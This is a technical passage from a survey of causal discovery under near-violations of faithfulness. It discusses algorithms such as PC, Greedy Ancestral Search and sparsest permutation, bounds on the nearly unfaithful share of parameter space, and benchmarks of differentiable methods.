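| Alarm | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 5 | 18 |
| Insurance | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 5 | 14 |
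| Barley | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.31 | 58 | 336 |
| Mildew | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.44 | 18 | 122 |

The earlier methods took about six seconds at most. On Alarm and Insurance, the improvements are small compared with the standard deviations, which are between 0.11 and 0.19. On Barley and Mildew, whose variables have many possible values, order 2 does worse than order 1 because its tests divide the data into too many cells. Order 1 does much better than the earlier methods on these two networks, though part of the gain may come from kOMB's switch to a different independence test when data are sparse. Looking for parity relations among four variables therefore helps only if the sample is large relative to the number of combinations of values. Even then, the output is a set of relevant variables with no arrows.

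### Never running the misleading test

An accidental independence does not affect an algorithm that never tests for it. Franquesa Monés, Zhang and Uhler (2026) use this fact in *On the Number of Conditional Independence Tests in Constraint-based Causal Discovery* to show that their algorithm, Greedy Ancestral Search, can be correct on an unfaithful distribution.

Their example starts with the linear triangle X₁ → X₂, X₁ → X₃, X₂ → X₃ and adds X₄, another cause of X₃ that is independent of X₁ and X₂. If a₁₂ = a₁₃a₂₃, then X₁ and X₂ are independent given X₃ and X₄, although an arrow joins them. The algorithm first finds that X₂ and X₄ are independent but become dependent given X₃. It infers that X₃ is downstream and leaves it out of the conditioning sets when testing the upstream variables. It therefore never tests whether X₁ and X₂ are independent given X₃ and X₄, so it keeps the edge between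 them and returns the correct equivalence class.

PC would get this example right too. It deletes the edges from X₄ to X₁ and X₂ in its first round, so X₄ is no longer a neighbour of either and does not enter their conditioning sets. PC tests X₁ and X₂ given X₃ alone, but the variation from X₄ prevents the cancellation. With a₁₂ = 0.4, a₁₃ = 0.8, a₂₃ = 0.5 and a coefficient of 1 on the arrow from X₄, the partial correlation given X₃ is about 0.16. The very conservative SGS tries every set. The extra tests help to expose violations, but each can also mislead, and here the algorithm would run the misleading test and delete the true edge.

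Greedy Ancestral Search was designed to reduce the number of independence tests. It runs a number of tests that is at most exponential in s, the size of the largest group of variables in which every pair is joined by an edge that the equivalence class leaves undirected. PC can run a number exponential in the largest number of neighbours of any variable, which is often much greater than s. Franquesa Monés and colleagues also prove that, even under faithfulness, any algorithm based on independence tests needs at least 2^s − s − 1 tests to rule out every other equivalence class.

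They do not yet know exactly which unfaithful distributions their algorithm can handle, and its reliance on dependencies to infer order can also lead to errors. On a dataset of aerofoil noise, the algorithm used 46 distinct tests, while PC used 104. The frequency of the sound and the chord length of the aerofoil were independent, but became dependent given the angle of attack. The algorithm therefore treated the angle as an effect of other variables, whereas PC correctly gave it no causes, since the experimenters had set it.

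## 2013: how much of the parameter space is nearly unfaithful

Whether these precautions are worthwhile depends on how common near-violations are, which the measure-zero theorems don't establish. Uhler and colleagues studied this for linear Gaussian models by drawing a graph's coefficients at random and counting how often λ-strong-faithfulness failed. This condition requires every partial correlation that the graph does not force to zero to exceed λ in absolute value. With λ = 0.01, it failed in about 90 percent of sparse random graphs with ten variables.

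### Six surfaces in a cube

One example is the linear model in which X₁ affects X₂ and both affect X₃. Every noise term has variance 1 and each coefficient lies between −1 and 1, so each choice of coefficients is a point in a cube. The graph joins all three pairs, so it implies no independencies, and any independence makes the distribution unfaithful. There are six independencies to consider, and each holds exactly where a polynomial in the coefficients is zero.

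| Pair | Given | Polynomial | Share of the cube where the partial correlation is at most λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ and X₂ | nothing | a₁₂ | 1.00λ |
| X₁ and X₃ | nothing | a₁₃ + a₁₂a₂₃ | 1.15λ |
| X₂ and X₃ | nothing | a₂₃ + a₁₂a₁₃ + a₁₂²a₂₃ | 0.99λ |
| X₁ and X₂ | X₃ | a₁₂ − a₁₃a₂₃ | 1.37λ |
| X₁ and X₃ | X₂ | a₁₃ | 1.15λ |
| X₂ and X₃ | X₁ | a₂₃ | 1.00λ |

The first three polynomials are covariances. The last three are conditional covariances multiplied by a positive quantity, which does not affect where they are zero.

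Three of the polynomials are zero on planes that each cut the cube in half, and the other three are zero on curved surfaces. For example, the surface a₁₃ + a₁₂a₂₃ = 0 is a saddle that reaches four corners of the cube. All six surfaces pass through the centre, where every coefficient is zero.

The surfaces on which a partial correlation is zero have no volume, but we cannot distinguish a partial correlation of zero from a very small one using a finite sample. We therefore need the volume of the layer around each surface in which the partial correlation is at most λ in absolute value. The layer's thickness varies from place to place because a partial correlation is a covariance divided by two standard deviations that also depend on the coefficients.

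The shares in the table hold for small λ. They follow from a formula that Lin, Uhler and colleagues (2012) derive by integrating the thickness over the surface in *Hypersurfaces and their singularities in partial correlation testing*. (The paper prints 5.48 instead of 1.37 for the fourth row because it drops a factor of one quarter.) The six shares total about 6.7λ. At λ = 0.01, after allowing for overlaps, a little over 6 percent of the cube is nearly unfaithful.

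The curved sheets matter only because PC isn't given the order of the variables. If the order were given, the first row and the last two, which concern the coefficients themselves, would be enough.

### Covariances as sums over paths

In larger graphs, one can read the polynomials off the arrows. The covariance of two variables is a sum over all routes that start at one variable, go backwards along zero or more arrows, and then go forwards along zero or more arrows to the other. Each route contributes the product of the coefficients along it. There are three routes from X₂ to X₃. The direct arrow contributes a₂₃. Going back to X₁ and then directly to X₃ contributes a₁₂a₁₃. Going back to X₁, forwards to X₂ again and then to X₃ contributes a₁₂²a₂₃.

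Conditioning on all the other variables leaves only the direct arrow and the common effects. Up to a positive factor, the conditional covariance of Xᵢ and Xⱼ is then

aᵢⱼ − Σₖ aᵢₖaⱼₖ,

where the sum runs over the variables that both of them affect. If one conditions on only some of the others, the polynomial mixes the two kinds of route. Uhler and colleagues write it out with a theorem that Ponstein published in 1966, which expresses determinants in terms of paths and loops in a graph.

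More arrows therefore mean more routes, higher degrees and more ways to cancel. They also mean more polynomials. Lin and colleagues count 11,520 for a graph that joins all pairs of ten variables, and 4,097 even for a ten-variable chain.

### An upper bound with unknown constants

For a graph with m arrows, Uhler and colleagues bound the nearly unfaithful share of the cube by

C(m) · c · (κλ)ᵏ · 2^(−m/2) · (sum of the degrees of all the polynomials).

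The proof has four steps.

1. Add up the volumes of the layers, ignoring overlaps.
2. Replace each partial correlation with a covariance. If the partial correlation is at most λ, the covariance is at most κλ, where κ is the largest conditional variance anywhere in the cube.
3. Bound the thickness of each layer. By the Łojasiewicz inequality, a point where a polynomial f has a small value must lie close to the surface where f is zero, at a distance of at most c|f|ᵏ for some positive constants c and k.
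4. Bound the area of each surface. By Crofton's formula, the area inside a ball is at most a constant, C(m), times the degree of the polynomial.

The bound grows with the number of polynomials and with their degrees. But nobody knows c and k for these polynomials, so the bound can't be used to calculate percentages. The proof also applies Crofton's formula to a ball of radius √2, which does not contain the whole cube if there are more than two coefficients. A ball of radius √m would contain it, but the constant would be larger.

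Area times thickness only approximates the volume around a curved surface, but mathematicians have also bounded that volume directly. *Volume estimates of sublevel sets of real polynomials* (2017) quotes a theorem by Wongkew for the points within distance δ of a surface of degree d, inside a ball of fixed size. For small δ, their volume is at most a constant times dδ. *On the volume of tubular neighborhoods of real algebraic varieties* (2012) notes that Wongkew left the constants unspecified and derives a full bound in terms of degrees. Basu and Lerario (2021), in *Hausdorff approximations and volume of tubes of singular algebraic sets*, prove bounds that do not require the surface to be smooth. All of these bounds use distance from the surface, so applying them to partial correlations still requires c and k.

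### Lower bounds for three families of graphs

Showing that near-violations are common requires a lower bound. Such a bound is hard to get for all graphs from the geometry alone, because some polynomials have no zeros in the cube. Uhler and colleagues therefore treat three families of graphs separately. For each, they state that the nearly unfaithful share of the parameter space is at least 1 − (1 − λ)^M, where M depends on the number of variables p.

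- In a tree whose arrows all point away from the root, M = p − 1.
- In a graph whose arrows form a single ring when one ignores their directions, M = p + (p − 1)(p − 2)/2.
- In the bipartite graph K(2, p − 2), one variable affects p − 2 others, which all affect a last one. Here M = (p − 2)(2^(p−3) + 1).

With ten variables, the bounds are as follows.

| Graph | M | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.001 |
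|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 9 | 61% | 9% | 0.9% |
| Ring | 46 | 99% | 37% | 4.5% |
| K(2, 8) | 1,032 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 64% |

The tree case has a short proof. Suppose an arrow from X to Y has coefficient a. Given X's parent, if it has one, X has variance 1 and Y is aX plus noise of variance 1, so their partial correlation is a/√(1 + a²). Its absolute value is at most |a|, so the model violates λ-strong-faithfulness whenever a lies between −λ and λ. A uniform coefficient lies in that range with probability λ, and the p − 1 coefficients are independent, so the probability that none lies in it is (1 − λ)^(p−1).

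This part of the problem also arises in ordinary regression. With p − 1 predictors and uniformly distributed coefficients, the chance that at least one coefficient is within λ of zero is exactly the same.

The argument also works for any other DAG. We order the variables so that every arrow points forward, and condition on everything before Y except X. The variance of X is then at most 1, so the partial correlation is again no larger than a. A graph with m arrows is therefore nearly unfaithful on at least 1 − (1 − λ)^m of its cube. For λ = 0.01, this lower bound is 10 percent for the ring and 15 percent for K(2, 8), far below the figures in the table.

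The higher figures come from counting the surfaces on which paths cancel. Uhler and colleagues show that each surface has at least the area of a flat plane across the cube. They then combine the layers by inclusion and exclusion, as for trees, adding the volumes, subtracting the overlaps of pairs, adding back the overlaps of triples, and so on. This gives 1 − (1 − λ)^M only if every overlap is as large as it would be for independent events. That condition holds in a tree because each layer restricts a different coefficient. The cancellation layers share coefficients, and Uhler and colleagues don't show that the condition still holds for them.

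In the triangle, the layers around a₁₂ = 0 and a₁₂ = a₁₃a₂₃ nearly coincide wherever a₁₃ or a₂₃ is small. For λ = 0.01, their overlap is more than four times as large as it would be if they were independent. Larger overlaps reduce the total volume the layers cover, so the product formula could overstate the nearly unfaithful share of the parameter space.

Uhler and colleagues plot the bounds against simulated shares for all three families and find that the bound for bipartite graphs approximates the simulations very well. The figure for K(2, 8) is therefore probably close to the true share, although the proof doesn't establish this.

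### Ten thousand random graphs at a time

The main simulations used random DAGs with 3, 5 or 10 variables and varied the average number of neighbours. For each setting, Uhler and colleagues generated 10,000 graphs with uniformly distributed coefficients and computed all the partial correlations. They treated values below 10⁻¹² as exact zeros and checked whether the smallest remaining value was below λ.

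The table below gives the results for ten variables with an average of two neighbours each. The last column is the sample size at which a test at the 5 percent level detects a correlation of λ with 80 percent power.

| λ | Share of models with a partial correlation below λ | Observations needed to detect λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | nearly 1 | 780 |
| 0.01 | about 0.9 | 78,000 |
| 0.001 | about 0.7 | 7.8 million |

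So even with several million observations, about seven in ten of these small, sparse models contain a dependence that a test could easily miss. The share rises with the number of variables, even if the average number of neighbours stays the same, and with the density of the graph.

### Weak arrows and cancellations

Some near-violations occur only because an arrow is weak. An investigator might not mind missing an effect of 0.01, so Uhler and colleagues repeated the simulations with every coefficient at least 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 in absolute value. This made near-violations less common in sparse graphs but had little effect in dense ones.

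Keeping the coefficients away from zero helped trees most. A covariance in a tree is a product of coefficients along a single path, times a factor of at least 1, so it cannot be zero unless a coefficient is. Rings improved less, because the difference between two products can be tiny even when all the coefficients are large. Bipartite graphs hardly improved, because they have many paths whose contributions can cancel.

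In the triangle, requiring all three coefficients to be at least 0.5 in absolute value removes the three flat layers and the layer for the unconditional correlation of X₂ and X₃. The other two layers take up a larger share of the remaining parameter space, from 1.15λ to 1.6λ for X₁ and X₃, and from 1.37λ to 2.3λ for X₁ and X₂ given X₃. The total share falls only from about 6.7λ to 3.9λ, and all of it now comes from cancellation between strong arrows, the kind that causes PC to make errors about large effects.

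Uhler and colleagues left open how restrictive k-triangle-faithfulness is by comparison. That assumption bounds each partial correlation relative to the coefficient of the arrow, so it allows weak arrows and rules out only cancellations. In the triangle, it fails on a fraction of about 0.8k of the cube for small k. The parameters k and λ are on different scales, but setting both to 0.01 excludes 0.8 percent of the cube under k-triangle-faithfulness, compared with 6 percent under λ-strong-faithfulness. *Nonlinearity, Feedback and Uniform Consistency in Causal Structural Learning* (2023) applies Uhler and colleagues' method to k-triangle-faithfulness for general graphs, but the comparison again contains unknown constants.

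### Where surfaces cross

The bounds so far depend on how many surfaces there are and how strongly they curve. Lin and colleagues found that singularities matter too. These are points where a surface crosses itself or comes to a sharp edge, and the layer around the surface is thicker there. They noticed this when simulated chains had more near-violations than stars with the same number of arrows, a difference the bounds for trees do not predict.

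Three functions on a square with sides from −1 to 1 show how large the bulge can be.

| Function | Share of the square where it is at most λ | λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| x | λ | 1% |
| xy | λ + λ ln(1/λ) | 5.6% |
| x²y³ | 3λ^(1/3) − 2λ^(1/2) | 45% |

The first function is zero on one line, and the second is zero on two lines that cross. The third is zero on the same two lines, but it is so flat near them that the layer where it is almost zero is much thicker.

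In general, Lin and colleagues prove that for a fixed graph the nearly unfaithful share behaves like

C · λ^ℓ · (ln 1/λ)^(m−1)

as λ goes to zero. Here m is no longer the number of arrows. The exponents ℓ and m, which algebraic geometers call the real log canonical threshold, depend on the worst singularity. A smooth surface has ℓ = 1 and m = 1, so its layer shrinks in proportion to λ. For a tree, ℓ = 1 and m is the length of the longest path, which is p − 1 for a chain but only 2 for a star.

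The worst case among four-variable graphs is the one from the car example, X → Z ← Y with Z → W. In a linear version, the partial correlation of X and Y given W is proportional to the coefficient on X → Z times the coefficient on Y → Z times the square of the coefficient on Z → W. The square gives ℓ = 1/2, so the layer shrinks only as √λ. It fills at least 32 percent of the cube for λ = 0.01 and at least 11 percent for λ = 0.001. Lin and colleagues checked all 965 dependencies in DAGs with four variables, and the dependence of X and Y given W in this graph is the only one with an ℓ other than 1.

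Complete graphs, which join every pair of variables, have no singularities, at least up to six variables. Lin and colleagues established this by computer algebra, and *Partial correlation hypersurfaces in Gaussian graphical models* (2018) later gave a combinatorial condition that covers these cases without such long calculations. So if λ is small enough, the nearly unfaithful share of the parameter space is smaller for a complete graph than for a chain, although the complete graph has far more arrows.

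For some graphs, however, λ must be very small before the formula is accurate. For a ten-variable chain and λ = 0.01, the leading term gives 5 percent. The true share is over 95 percent, because the correlation between the two ends alone is below 0.01 on that much of the cube. For a ten-variable star, the leading term gives 553 percent. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation is very bad for chains and suggest fitting the lower-order terms to simulations. Their theory explains why some graphs are worse than others in the limit, but the simulations are a better guide for samples of realistic size.

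### Which near-violations affect PC

A model counts as nearly unfaithful if even one of thousands of partial correlations is too small. The PC algorithm can still get the graph right if the small one is, say, the correlation between the two ends of a chain.

Adjacency-faithfulness counts only the partial correlations between variables joined by an arrow. For the ten-variable chain and λ = 0.01, this lowers the nearly unfaithful share from over 95 percent to about 10 percent. PC also has to orient the arrows, so the restricted version of strong faithfulness adds the dependencies between unjoined variables with a common neighbour, which raises the share to about a third by a rough calculation. The restriction removes less in a star, because any two of its outer variables share a neighbour.

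Uhler and colleagues reran their simulations using only the partial correlations between variables joined by an arrow, conditioning on sets no larger than the largest number of neighbours of any variable. For general ten-variable graphs, the nearly unfaithful share of the parameter space fell only slightly, mostly in sparse graphs. Their bounds for trees and bipartite graphs are unchanged under this restriction. For rings of ten variables, the exponent drops from 46 to 28, which lowers the bound at λ = 0.01 from 37 to 25 percent. The harmless near-violations in chains are therefore not typical of graphs in which paths can cancel.

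Even the restricted version includes some tests that PC does not run. In the car graph, X and Y share the neighbour Z, so the restricted version covers their partial correlation given W. The layer for that correlation fills a third of the cube, but almost all of that third is harmless to PC, because PC deletes the edge between X and Y in its first round, since they are independent, and never tests the pair given W.

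The criterion also doesn't distinguish one mistake from a hundred. The model in Kalisch and Bühlmann's largest simulation had 2,187 variables and almost certainly violated strong faithfulness at any useful λ, yet PC found 80 percent of the true edges. The volumes are a reason to doubt that PC will recover a whole graph without error, but they don't show how many edges it will get wrong.

### How many variables a sample can support

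Kalisch and Bühlmann's theorem about PC with many variables requires strong faithfulness with λ of order √(q · log p / n), where n is the sample size, p the number of variables and q the largest number of neighbours. Uhler and colleagues asked when random coefficients would satisfy that condition. Their lower bounds on the probability of a violation must go to zero as n grows, which limits how fast p can grow. The last column of the table ignores constants.

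| Graph | p must grow more slowly than | With n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Trees with a limited number of neighbours | √(n / log n) | 270 |
| Stars | (n / log n)^(1/3) | 42 |
| Rings | (n / log n)^(1/4) | 16 |
| K(2, p − 2) | log n | 14 |

Under PC's restricted conditions, rings move to the first row, but bipartite graphs do not move. The limits for trees and stars follow from the bound with the short proof above, and the other two depend on the product formula.

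The theorem is still correct, but random coefficients hardly ever meet its condition when there are more variables than observations. Uhler and colleagues conclude that the consistency of PC in that setting seems "rather unrealistic" unless the coefficients' distribution is very different from uniform.

### How much depends on the distribution of coefficients

Zhang and Spirtes note that exact violations have probability zero under every prior with a density. The probability of near-violations, however, depends greatly on the prior. All the surfaces pass through the point where every coefficient is zero, so a prior that favours small coefficients, such as a Gaussian centred on zero, gives a larger nearly unfaithful share than the uniform prior, while one that favours values near −1 and 1 gives a smaller share. Lin and colleagues add that, for a given range of coefficients, changing from one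 positive density to another affects only the constant C in their formula and not the exponents.

Changing the range itself can affect the exponents. In one of their four-variable graphs, a conditional covariance is a₁₃ times

a₂₃a₂₄a₃₄ + a₂₄² + 1.

The second factor is never zero when all coefficients lie between −1 and 1. It is zero at a₂₃ = −2 and a₂₄ = a₃₄ = 1, so a larger cube can contain a cancellation that the smaller one does not.

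If the coefficients range from −r to r, the lower bounds hold with λ/r in place of λ, so a range ten times wider lowers the bound for the ten-variable tree from 9 percent to 0.9 percent. But large coefficients also create near-violations, because variables then almost determine each other. In a chain X₁ → X₂ → X₃ with both coefficients equal to 10, the correlation of X₁ and X₂ is 0.995. Their partial correlation given X₃ is only 0.099, because X₃ nearly determines X₂.

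Assuming that all noise terms have variance 1 loses little generality. Dividing each variable by the standard deviation of its noise turns any linear model into one with unit noise variance and rescaled coefficients, without changing the partial correlations. Allowing unequal noise variances is therefore equivalent to changing the distribution over the coefficients. The assumption would matter more for an algorithm that exploits equal noise variances. An investigator who knew that every model in these simulations has equal noise variances could order the variables without strong faithfulness, as Daskalakis and colleagues showed, so the volumes limit only methods that rely on partial correlations alone.

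For discrete variables, the share also depends on the measure of dependence. *Faithfulness and learning hypergraphs from discrete distributions* (Klimova, Uhler and Rudas, 2014) compares three measures for a pair of yes-or-no variables: the logarithm of the odds ratio, Yule's coefficient, which rescales the odds ratio to run from −1 to 1, and the difference between the two conditional probabilities. If the conditional probabilities are uniformly distributed and λ is small, the shares within λ of zero are about λ/3, 2λ/3 and 2λ respectively. At λ = 0.1, these are about 3, 7 and 19 percent of the same set of distributions.

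Klimova and colleagues also find cases where the product formula is exact. One is a chain of yes-or-no variables, where each link has its own conditional probabilities, so the links behave independently. If ν is the share for one link, the share for L links is 1 − (1 − ν)^L. With the log odds ratio, nine links and λ = 0.01, the share is 3 percent. Their condition covers only the links, so this figure is comparable to the 10 percent for arrows in the Gaussian chain, not the 95 percent for all partial correlations.

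There is less evidence on nonlinear relations. *Estimating Joint Interventional Distributions from Marginal Interventional Data* (2024) reports that later work on nonlinear models and neural causal discovery confirmed what Uhler and colleagues had found. The basic difficulty remains because two nonlinear effects can also nearly cancel, but nonlinearity changes the surfaces, and none of the percentages above apply.

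A figure like 90 percent undermines the inference from "exact violations have measure zero" to "violations are not a practical concern". To draw that inference for a dense graph, an investigator would need a reason to think that real coefficients avoid cancellations, and assuming that all the effects are strong does not provide one. The figure is not an estimate of how often PC fails in genomics or epidemiology, because no one has a good argument that real coefficients are uniformly distributed.

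## From 2013: learning graphs from sparsity, interventions and pooled data

PC deletes an edge as soon as one test finds the two variables independent, so a single near-cancellation is enough to make it delete a true edge. Several later methods avoid depending on any one test. Some compare whole graphs, some pool several data sets, and one replaces independence tests with experiments.

### The order with the fewest edges

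*Learning directed acyclic graphs based on sparsest permutations* (Raskutti and Uhler, 2013) proposed an algorithm that tries every order of the variables. For each order, it builds a graph with an arrow from X to a later variable Y if the two are dependent given all the other variables before Y. If the test results are correct, each graph satisfies the Markov property. The algorithm keeps the orders whose graphs have the fewest arrows.

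Their example of a cancellation has four variables. These coefficients produce it, with independent noise terms of variance 1:

X₁ = ε₁, X₂ = X₁ + ε₂, X₃ = 2X₂ + ε₃, X₄ = X₁ + X₃ + ε₄.

The true graph is the chain X₁ → X₂ → X₃ → X₄ plus the arrow X₁ → X₄. X₁ and X₂ have a correlation of 0.71, but they are independent given X₄, because conditioning on their common effect creates a dependence that exactly offsets the one from the arrow X₁ → X₂. PC tests for this conditional independence and deletes the edge between X₁ and X₂. It outputs X₁ → X₄ ← X₃ – X₂, which implies that X₁ and X₂ are marginally independent.

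The sparsest permutation algorithm gets this right. The true order gives four edges, since X₁ and X₃ are independent given X₂, and X₂ and X₄ are independent given X₁ and X₃. To use the accidental independence, an order must place X₃ last and X₄ before X₁ or X₂. The order X₁, X₄, X₂, X₃, for example, omits the edge between X₁ and X₂ but loses both genuine independencies, so its graph has five edges. The result would be the same if the cancellation were only approximate and the test missed the remaining dependence.

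Raskutti and Uhler prove that, when the test results are correct, the algorithm succeeds if and only if the true DAG has fewer edges than every DAG outside its equivalence class that satisfies the Markov property. They call this condition the sparsest Markov representation assumption. Adjacency-faithfulness and orientation-faithfulness together imply it, and the example shows that it is strictly weaker than the two combined.

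The algorithm still fails in triangles where two paths cancel. Suppose X₁ affects X₂, both affect X₃, and the two paths from X₁ to X₃ cancel. The true graph has three edges but the collider X₁ → X₂ ← X₃ has only two, so the algorithm picks the collider, as PC does. With coefficients 0.5, 0.8 and −0.38, the cancellation is only approximate, but the algorithm still usually picks the collider with 1,000 observations.

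In intermediate cases, the sparsest permutation algorithm can end in a tie. In the example with window, thermostat setting, heating and temperature, PC misses the arrow from window to temperature and gives no warning. The sparsest permutation algorithm finds two equivalence classes with four edges each, the correct one and one in which the temperature drives the heating. Raskutti and Uhler prove that in linear Gaussian models that satisfy triangle-faithfulness, the true class is always among those this algorithm returns.

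The sparsest permutation algorithm is more vulnerable than PC to the opposite error, in which a test indicates a dependence that doesn't exist. Suppose the true graph is a chain of four variables, and a test wrongly indicates that the two ends are dependent given both middle variables. PC may already have removed the edge between the ends after conditioning on one middle variable. But the error makes every ordering of the variables give at least four edges, so the sparsest permutation algorithm cannot recover the chain.

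To get a guarantee at finite sample sizes, Raskutti and Uhler treat every partial correlation of at most λ as zero and assume that the true graph is still the sparsest. This assumption is strictly weaker than λ-strong-faithfulness and is enough for uniform consistency. The method therefore works despite some near-violations of faithfulness, such as the one in the four-variable example, but weak arrows and near-cancellations in triangles still violate the new assumption. Nobody had measured how much of the parameter space the new assumption excludes. Raskutti and Uhler expected this to be harder than for strong faithfulness, because it would require comparing all orderings of the variables as well as measuring volumes.

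They tested the algorithm on random linear models with three to eight variables and coefficients between 0.25 and 1 in absolute value. With 1,000 or 10,000 observations, it found the correct set of edges, ignoring direction, more often than PC, mainly because PC missed edges. It also beat greedy equivalence search (GES), which searches for the best-scoring graph by changing one edge at a time, except on graphs with an edge between every pair of variables.

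Eight variables can be ordered in 40,320 ways, and twenty in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. *Greedy Relaxations of the Sparsest Permutation Algorithm* (2022) therefore searches only some orders, and reports consistently accurate results on linear Gaussian models with up to 100 variables.

### Penalized likelihood

One can also skip the tests and score each graph by how well it fits. Van de Geer and Bühlmann (2013), in *ℓ₀-penalized maximum likelihood for sparse directed acyclic graphs*, analysed an estimator for linear Gaussian models that regresses each variable on its parents and minimises

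Σⱼ log(residual variance of Xⱼ) + τ · (number of arrows).

The penalty τ is the improvement in fit that an extra arrow must provide. Exact minimisation is feasible for up to about 20 variables, and larger problems need a greedy search such as GES. Raskutti and Uhler show that the penalised method is equivalent to the sparsest permutation algorithm if the true covariances are known.

Scoring does not make a near-cancellation easier to detect. In the triangle with coefficients 0.5, 0.8 and −0.38, replacing the true graph with the collider increases the first term by only 0.00024. The Bayesian information criterion sets τ to (log n)/n, which is 0.0069 for 1,000 observations. The collider therefore scores better than the true graph until the sample reaches roughly 40,000 observations.

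Van de Geer and Bühlmann replace strong faithfulness with a condition on regression coefficients, which later authors call permutation beta-min. For any order of the variables, one can regress each variable on all the earlier ones. In every order, at least a fixed proportion of the nonzero coefficients must exceed a noise level of about √(log p / n), where p is the number of variables. (The level is higher if the graph has far fewer arrows than variables.)

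This, together with limits on the variances and the number of parents, guarantees that the estimated graph has about as many arrows as the sparsest graph that fits the distribution. The estimated coefficients are also close to the true regression coefficients for the order the method chooses. But that order can be wrong, and some arrows can be missing or false, so the guarantee mainly concerns how well the graph describes the distribution.

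Recovering the sparsest graph exactly requires every nonzero coefficient, in every ordering of the variables, to exceed a higher threshold, of order s√(log p / n), where s is the number of arrows. With 100 variables and 100 arrows, and ignoring constants, lowering this threshold to 0.2 takes more than a million observations. The sparsest graph must also belong to the true equivalence class. Van de Geer and Bühlmann assume ordinary faithfulness for that step, though the sparsest Markov representation assumption would be enough.

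Van de Geer and Bühlmann describe their basic condition as not directly comparable with strong faithfulness, but it is easier to satisfy in a long chain where neighbours all have the same correlation. Strong faithfulness fails there because distant variables are almost independent. However, if each variable in the chain is regressed on those before it in any ordering, it has at most two nonzero coefficients, and only a limited share of these can be tiny. The basic condition therefore holds even with many more variables than observations. Van de Geer and Bühlmann extend this argument to chains in which each variable depends on a fixed number of predecessors, but not to general graphs.

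The strict condition for exact recovery is much closer to strong faithfulness. For any two variables and any conditioning set, there is an order that starts with the conditioning set and continues with the two variables. In that order, the coefficient between the two variables is their partial correlation given the set, times a ratio of standard deviations. A minimum on every nonzero coefficient in every order is therefore also a minimum on every nonzero partial correlation, up to those ratios. A near-cancellation violates the strict condition, although an exact cancellation satisfies it because the coefficient is zero. For exact recovery, penalized likelihood therefore still excludes near-violations, through the beta-min condition. It tolerates some of them only if the investigator accepts an approximate graph.

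The condition becomes much milder if all noise terms have the same variance. Van de Geer and Bühlmann then need a minimum size only for the coefficients of the true graph, provided that wrong orderings of the variables produce noticeably unequal noise variances. Near-cancellations no longer matter, but the investigator has to know that the noise variances are equal.

### Benchmarks of differentiable methods

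Many newer methods minimise a similar score by gradient descent. The first, NOTEARS (2018), represents a graph as a matrix of coefficients and requires a smooth function of that matrix to equal zero, which happens exactly when the graph has no directed loops.

In *The Robustness of Differentiable Causal Discovery in Misspecified Scenarios*, Yi, He and colleagues (2025) compared these methods with older ones on simulated data. For the unfaithful data, they adjusted the mechanisms so that wherever one variable affected another both directly and through a third, the two effects cancelled. For linear models with ten variables and 2,000 observations, the table gives the average number of edges one would have to add, delete or reverse to correct the output.

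| Method | Ordinary data | Cancelling effects | Ordinary data, standardized |
|---|---|---|---|
| PC | 12.4 | 13.9 | 12.4 |
| GES | 13.8 | 17.8 | 13.8 |
| NOTEARS | 1.5 | 2.7 | 18.0 |
| GOLEM | 1.4 | 2.1 | 17.5 |
| DAGMA | 1.2 | 2.1 | 17.9 |
| Random graph | 25.6 | 26.1 | 26.7 |

The cancellations hardly affected the three differentiable methods, NOTEARS, GOLEM and DAGMA. But these methods did worse than PC once every variable was rescaled to variance 1, even though rescaling does not change the graph or any partial correlation.

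The likely reason is that the simulations gave every noise term the same variance. Loh and Bühlmann proved that minimizing squared error then finds the true DAG in large samples, whether or not paths cancel. Standardizing the data removes this information about the variances. Yi and colleagues attribute the small decline under cancellation to a doubling of the ratio of the largest to the smallest noise variance, but their calculation counts part of the second variable's effect on the third as noise. In their equations as written, every noise term still has variance 1, so the theorem still applies, which would explain why the errors stayed so low. For linear data, these methods therefore rely instead on an assumption about noise variances, and whether it holds depends on the units of measurement. Yi and colleagues note that a different loss function can make the methods insensitive to units,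 but without equal variances a method has to rely on sparsity again.

The comparison also makes every method look better than it would in practice, because Yi and colleagues chose the settings that worked best on each data set, which an investigator can't do without knowing the true graph.

Results for nonlinear data were much worse. Three differentiable methods based on neural networks made 12 to 14 errors on ordinary ten-variable data and 9 to 11 on data with cancellations. Yi and colleagues suggest that cancelled effects make sparse graphs easier to infer. CAM, which fits a separate smooth curve for each parent, made 4.7 errors on ordinary data and 7.1 with cancellations, although the simulated mechanisms suited it.

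Olko, Gajewski and colleagues (2025), in *Since Faithfulness Fails*, are more pessimistic about neural methods. In their experiments, the networks could not reliably distinguish existing arrows from missing ones, even in small graphs with fairly large samples. They found that faithfulness is likely to fail at any reasonable sample size and that its failure directly harms these methods. They doubt that refining the current approach will fix this. Neural methods had low accuracy in both benchmarks, and the strong linear results give little reason to expect better from real data measured in arbitrary units.

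### Several data sets with one order

A cancellation that depends on exact coefficients is unlikely to recur in another population. In *Leveraging heterogeneity for identifiability*, Chang and Taskin (2026) use this to learn several graphs at once. They assume that the data sets share one causal order, but the arrows and their strengths can differ. In gene regulation, for example, an upstream gene rarely becomes a downstream one. Their method scores each order on every data set and combines the scores, so an order that scores well on one data set because of a cancellation can score poorly on the others.

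Whether it loses depends on the other graphs. Suppose the true order is X₁, X₂, X₃, and in one data set all three arrows are present but X₂ and X₃ happen to be uncorrelated. If we score each order by its number of edges and ignore sampling error, two orders compare as follows.

| Data set | Edges in the order X₁, X₂, X₃ | Edges in the order X₂, X₃, X₁ |
|---|---|---|
| All three arrows, with the cancellation | 3 | 2 |
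| All three arrows, no cancellation | 3 | 3 |
| X₂ ← X₁ → X₃ | 2 | 3 |

Adding data sets of the second kind never helps, because a graph that joins every pair has three edges in any order. Adding one data set of the third kind produces a tie. Adding two gives the wrong order eight edges and the correct order seven, so the wrong order loses. Pooling therefore requires data sets with different graphs as well as different coefficients.

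Pooling can also orient arrows that a single data set cannot, as Chang and Taskin point out. If the graphs differ enough, the combined score determines the whole order except for which of the first two variables comes first. For 20 variables, this requires that independencies can determine the direction of each of 19 particular arrows in at least one data set. Under a standard model of random graphs, a number of data sets proportional to log p is enough. If all the graphs are identical, pooling does not narrow down the order.

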